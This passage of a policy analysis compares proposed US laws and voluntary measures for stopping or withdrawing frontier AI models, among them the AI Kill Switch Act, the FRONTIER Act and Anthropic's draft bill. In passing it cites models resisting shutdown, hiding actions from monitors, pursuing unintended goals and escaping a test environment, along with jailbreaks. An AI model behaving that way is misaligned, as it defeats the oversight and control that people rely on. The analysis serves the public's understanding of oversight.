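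In August, Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and to add rules on containing models during tests. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. House records show that Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. In the op-ed, Lieu used the Fable 5 episode to argue for the bill, which he compared to agencies' powers to recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and unsafe cars.

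The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the July 13 text on Lieu's website, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access to it, or suspend particular accounts. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. When setting the standard for shutdown capability, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version, as Fable 5 already does with blocked requests.

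The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced that the bill would let the Secretary act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the July 13 text requires that a covered incident "has occurred". Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. No such incident was publicly known on June 12, so the bill would probably not have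 let the government withdraw Fable 5.

The bill's emergency power might not cover the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment either. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. A lawyer could argue that a model that has left the controlled environment is no longer being tested, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in one. Congress could easily remove the doubt by clarifying the definition.

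The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the model may return. A company could therefore end up where Anthropic did, with its model offline and no published account of what would count as a repair. It would be better off in court, though, because the bill expressly provides for review.

The next table applies both bills and an export order to the four defects.

| Defect | Export order | FRONTIER Act order | AI Kill Switch Act order |
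|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that helps foreign hackers | Foreign users only, if hosted access is an export | Yes, if the risk is imminent and large enough | Probably only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Dangerous advice to users at home | No | No | Possibly, after ten deaths |
| Help with biological weapons for anyone | Foreign users only, if hosted access is an export | Yes, if the risk is imminent and large enough | Probably only after the same level of harm |
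| Model beyond control in the developer's network | No | Yes, if the risk is imminent and large enough | Yes, unless it happens during structured testing |

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a draft AI safety bill in Congress when Politico published it on October 16. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

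This would give a company much more protection than it had in June, and critics thought it went too far. Hashim notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model online.

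The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the easiest audits at the lowest price. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against abuse, an understandable concern after Anthropic's experience in June. He also said that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, and that the threshold for using the power should not be so high that officials never use it.

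Cimino added that the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls", as Mowshowitz quotes him. Stanciuc, however, reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. They could both be correct, because an is-informed letter imposes a license requirement without formally suspending the model. If so, officials could either prove a catastrophic risk to a skeptical judge or send another export letter the same afternoon, and many would choose the letter.

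Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the parts of its draft proposal that would override state law. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

### Amodei's outline

Before he received the June 12 letter, Amodei wrote in an essay that month, quoted by Rozenshtein, that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

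In his more ambitious November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause because he thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable, and because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

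These ideas address the fourth defect better than the first. An evaluator inside the company might notice a model escaping control before the public has used it, and a waiting period would give her time to look. The ideas are less relevant to patching a model already in service. The outline is not a bill, so it does not yet specify who would order a repair, on what evidence, or when a withdrawn model could return.

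Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to its own advantage. This is a real risk, because a large company can pay evaluators and endure waiting periods more easily than a small one. But it does not show that the safeguards would fail, and lawmakers could reduce the risk by exempting smaller developers.

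Lorica (2026) raised a practical objection about definitions in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, written four weeks earlier about similar proposals. He asked whether a company would break a ban on self-improvement by letting a coding agent improve its training software. He also asked who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough to help build its successor. A law that left those questions to one official's judgment would have some of the same problems as the June 12 letter.

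### The White House accord

The administration's approach so far is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

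Outside auditors could find a jailbreak before Amazon or an attacker does, and they might also notice the fourth defect, which export control misses. Common standards could make companies easier to compare. But a voluntary accord gives no official the legal power to order a patch or withdrawal, and it cannot bind a company that has not signed.

Breaking a promise in the accord might still have legal consequences. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a company promised outside audits and never arranged them, a state could accuse it of misleading customers. But that case would be about the false statement, and the unsafe model could stay online during the litigation.
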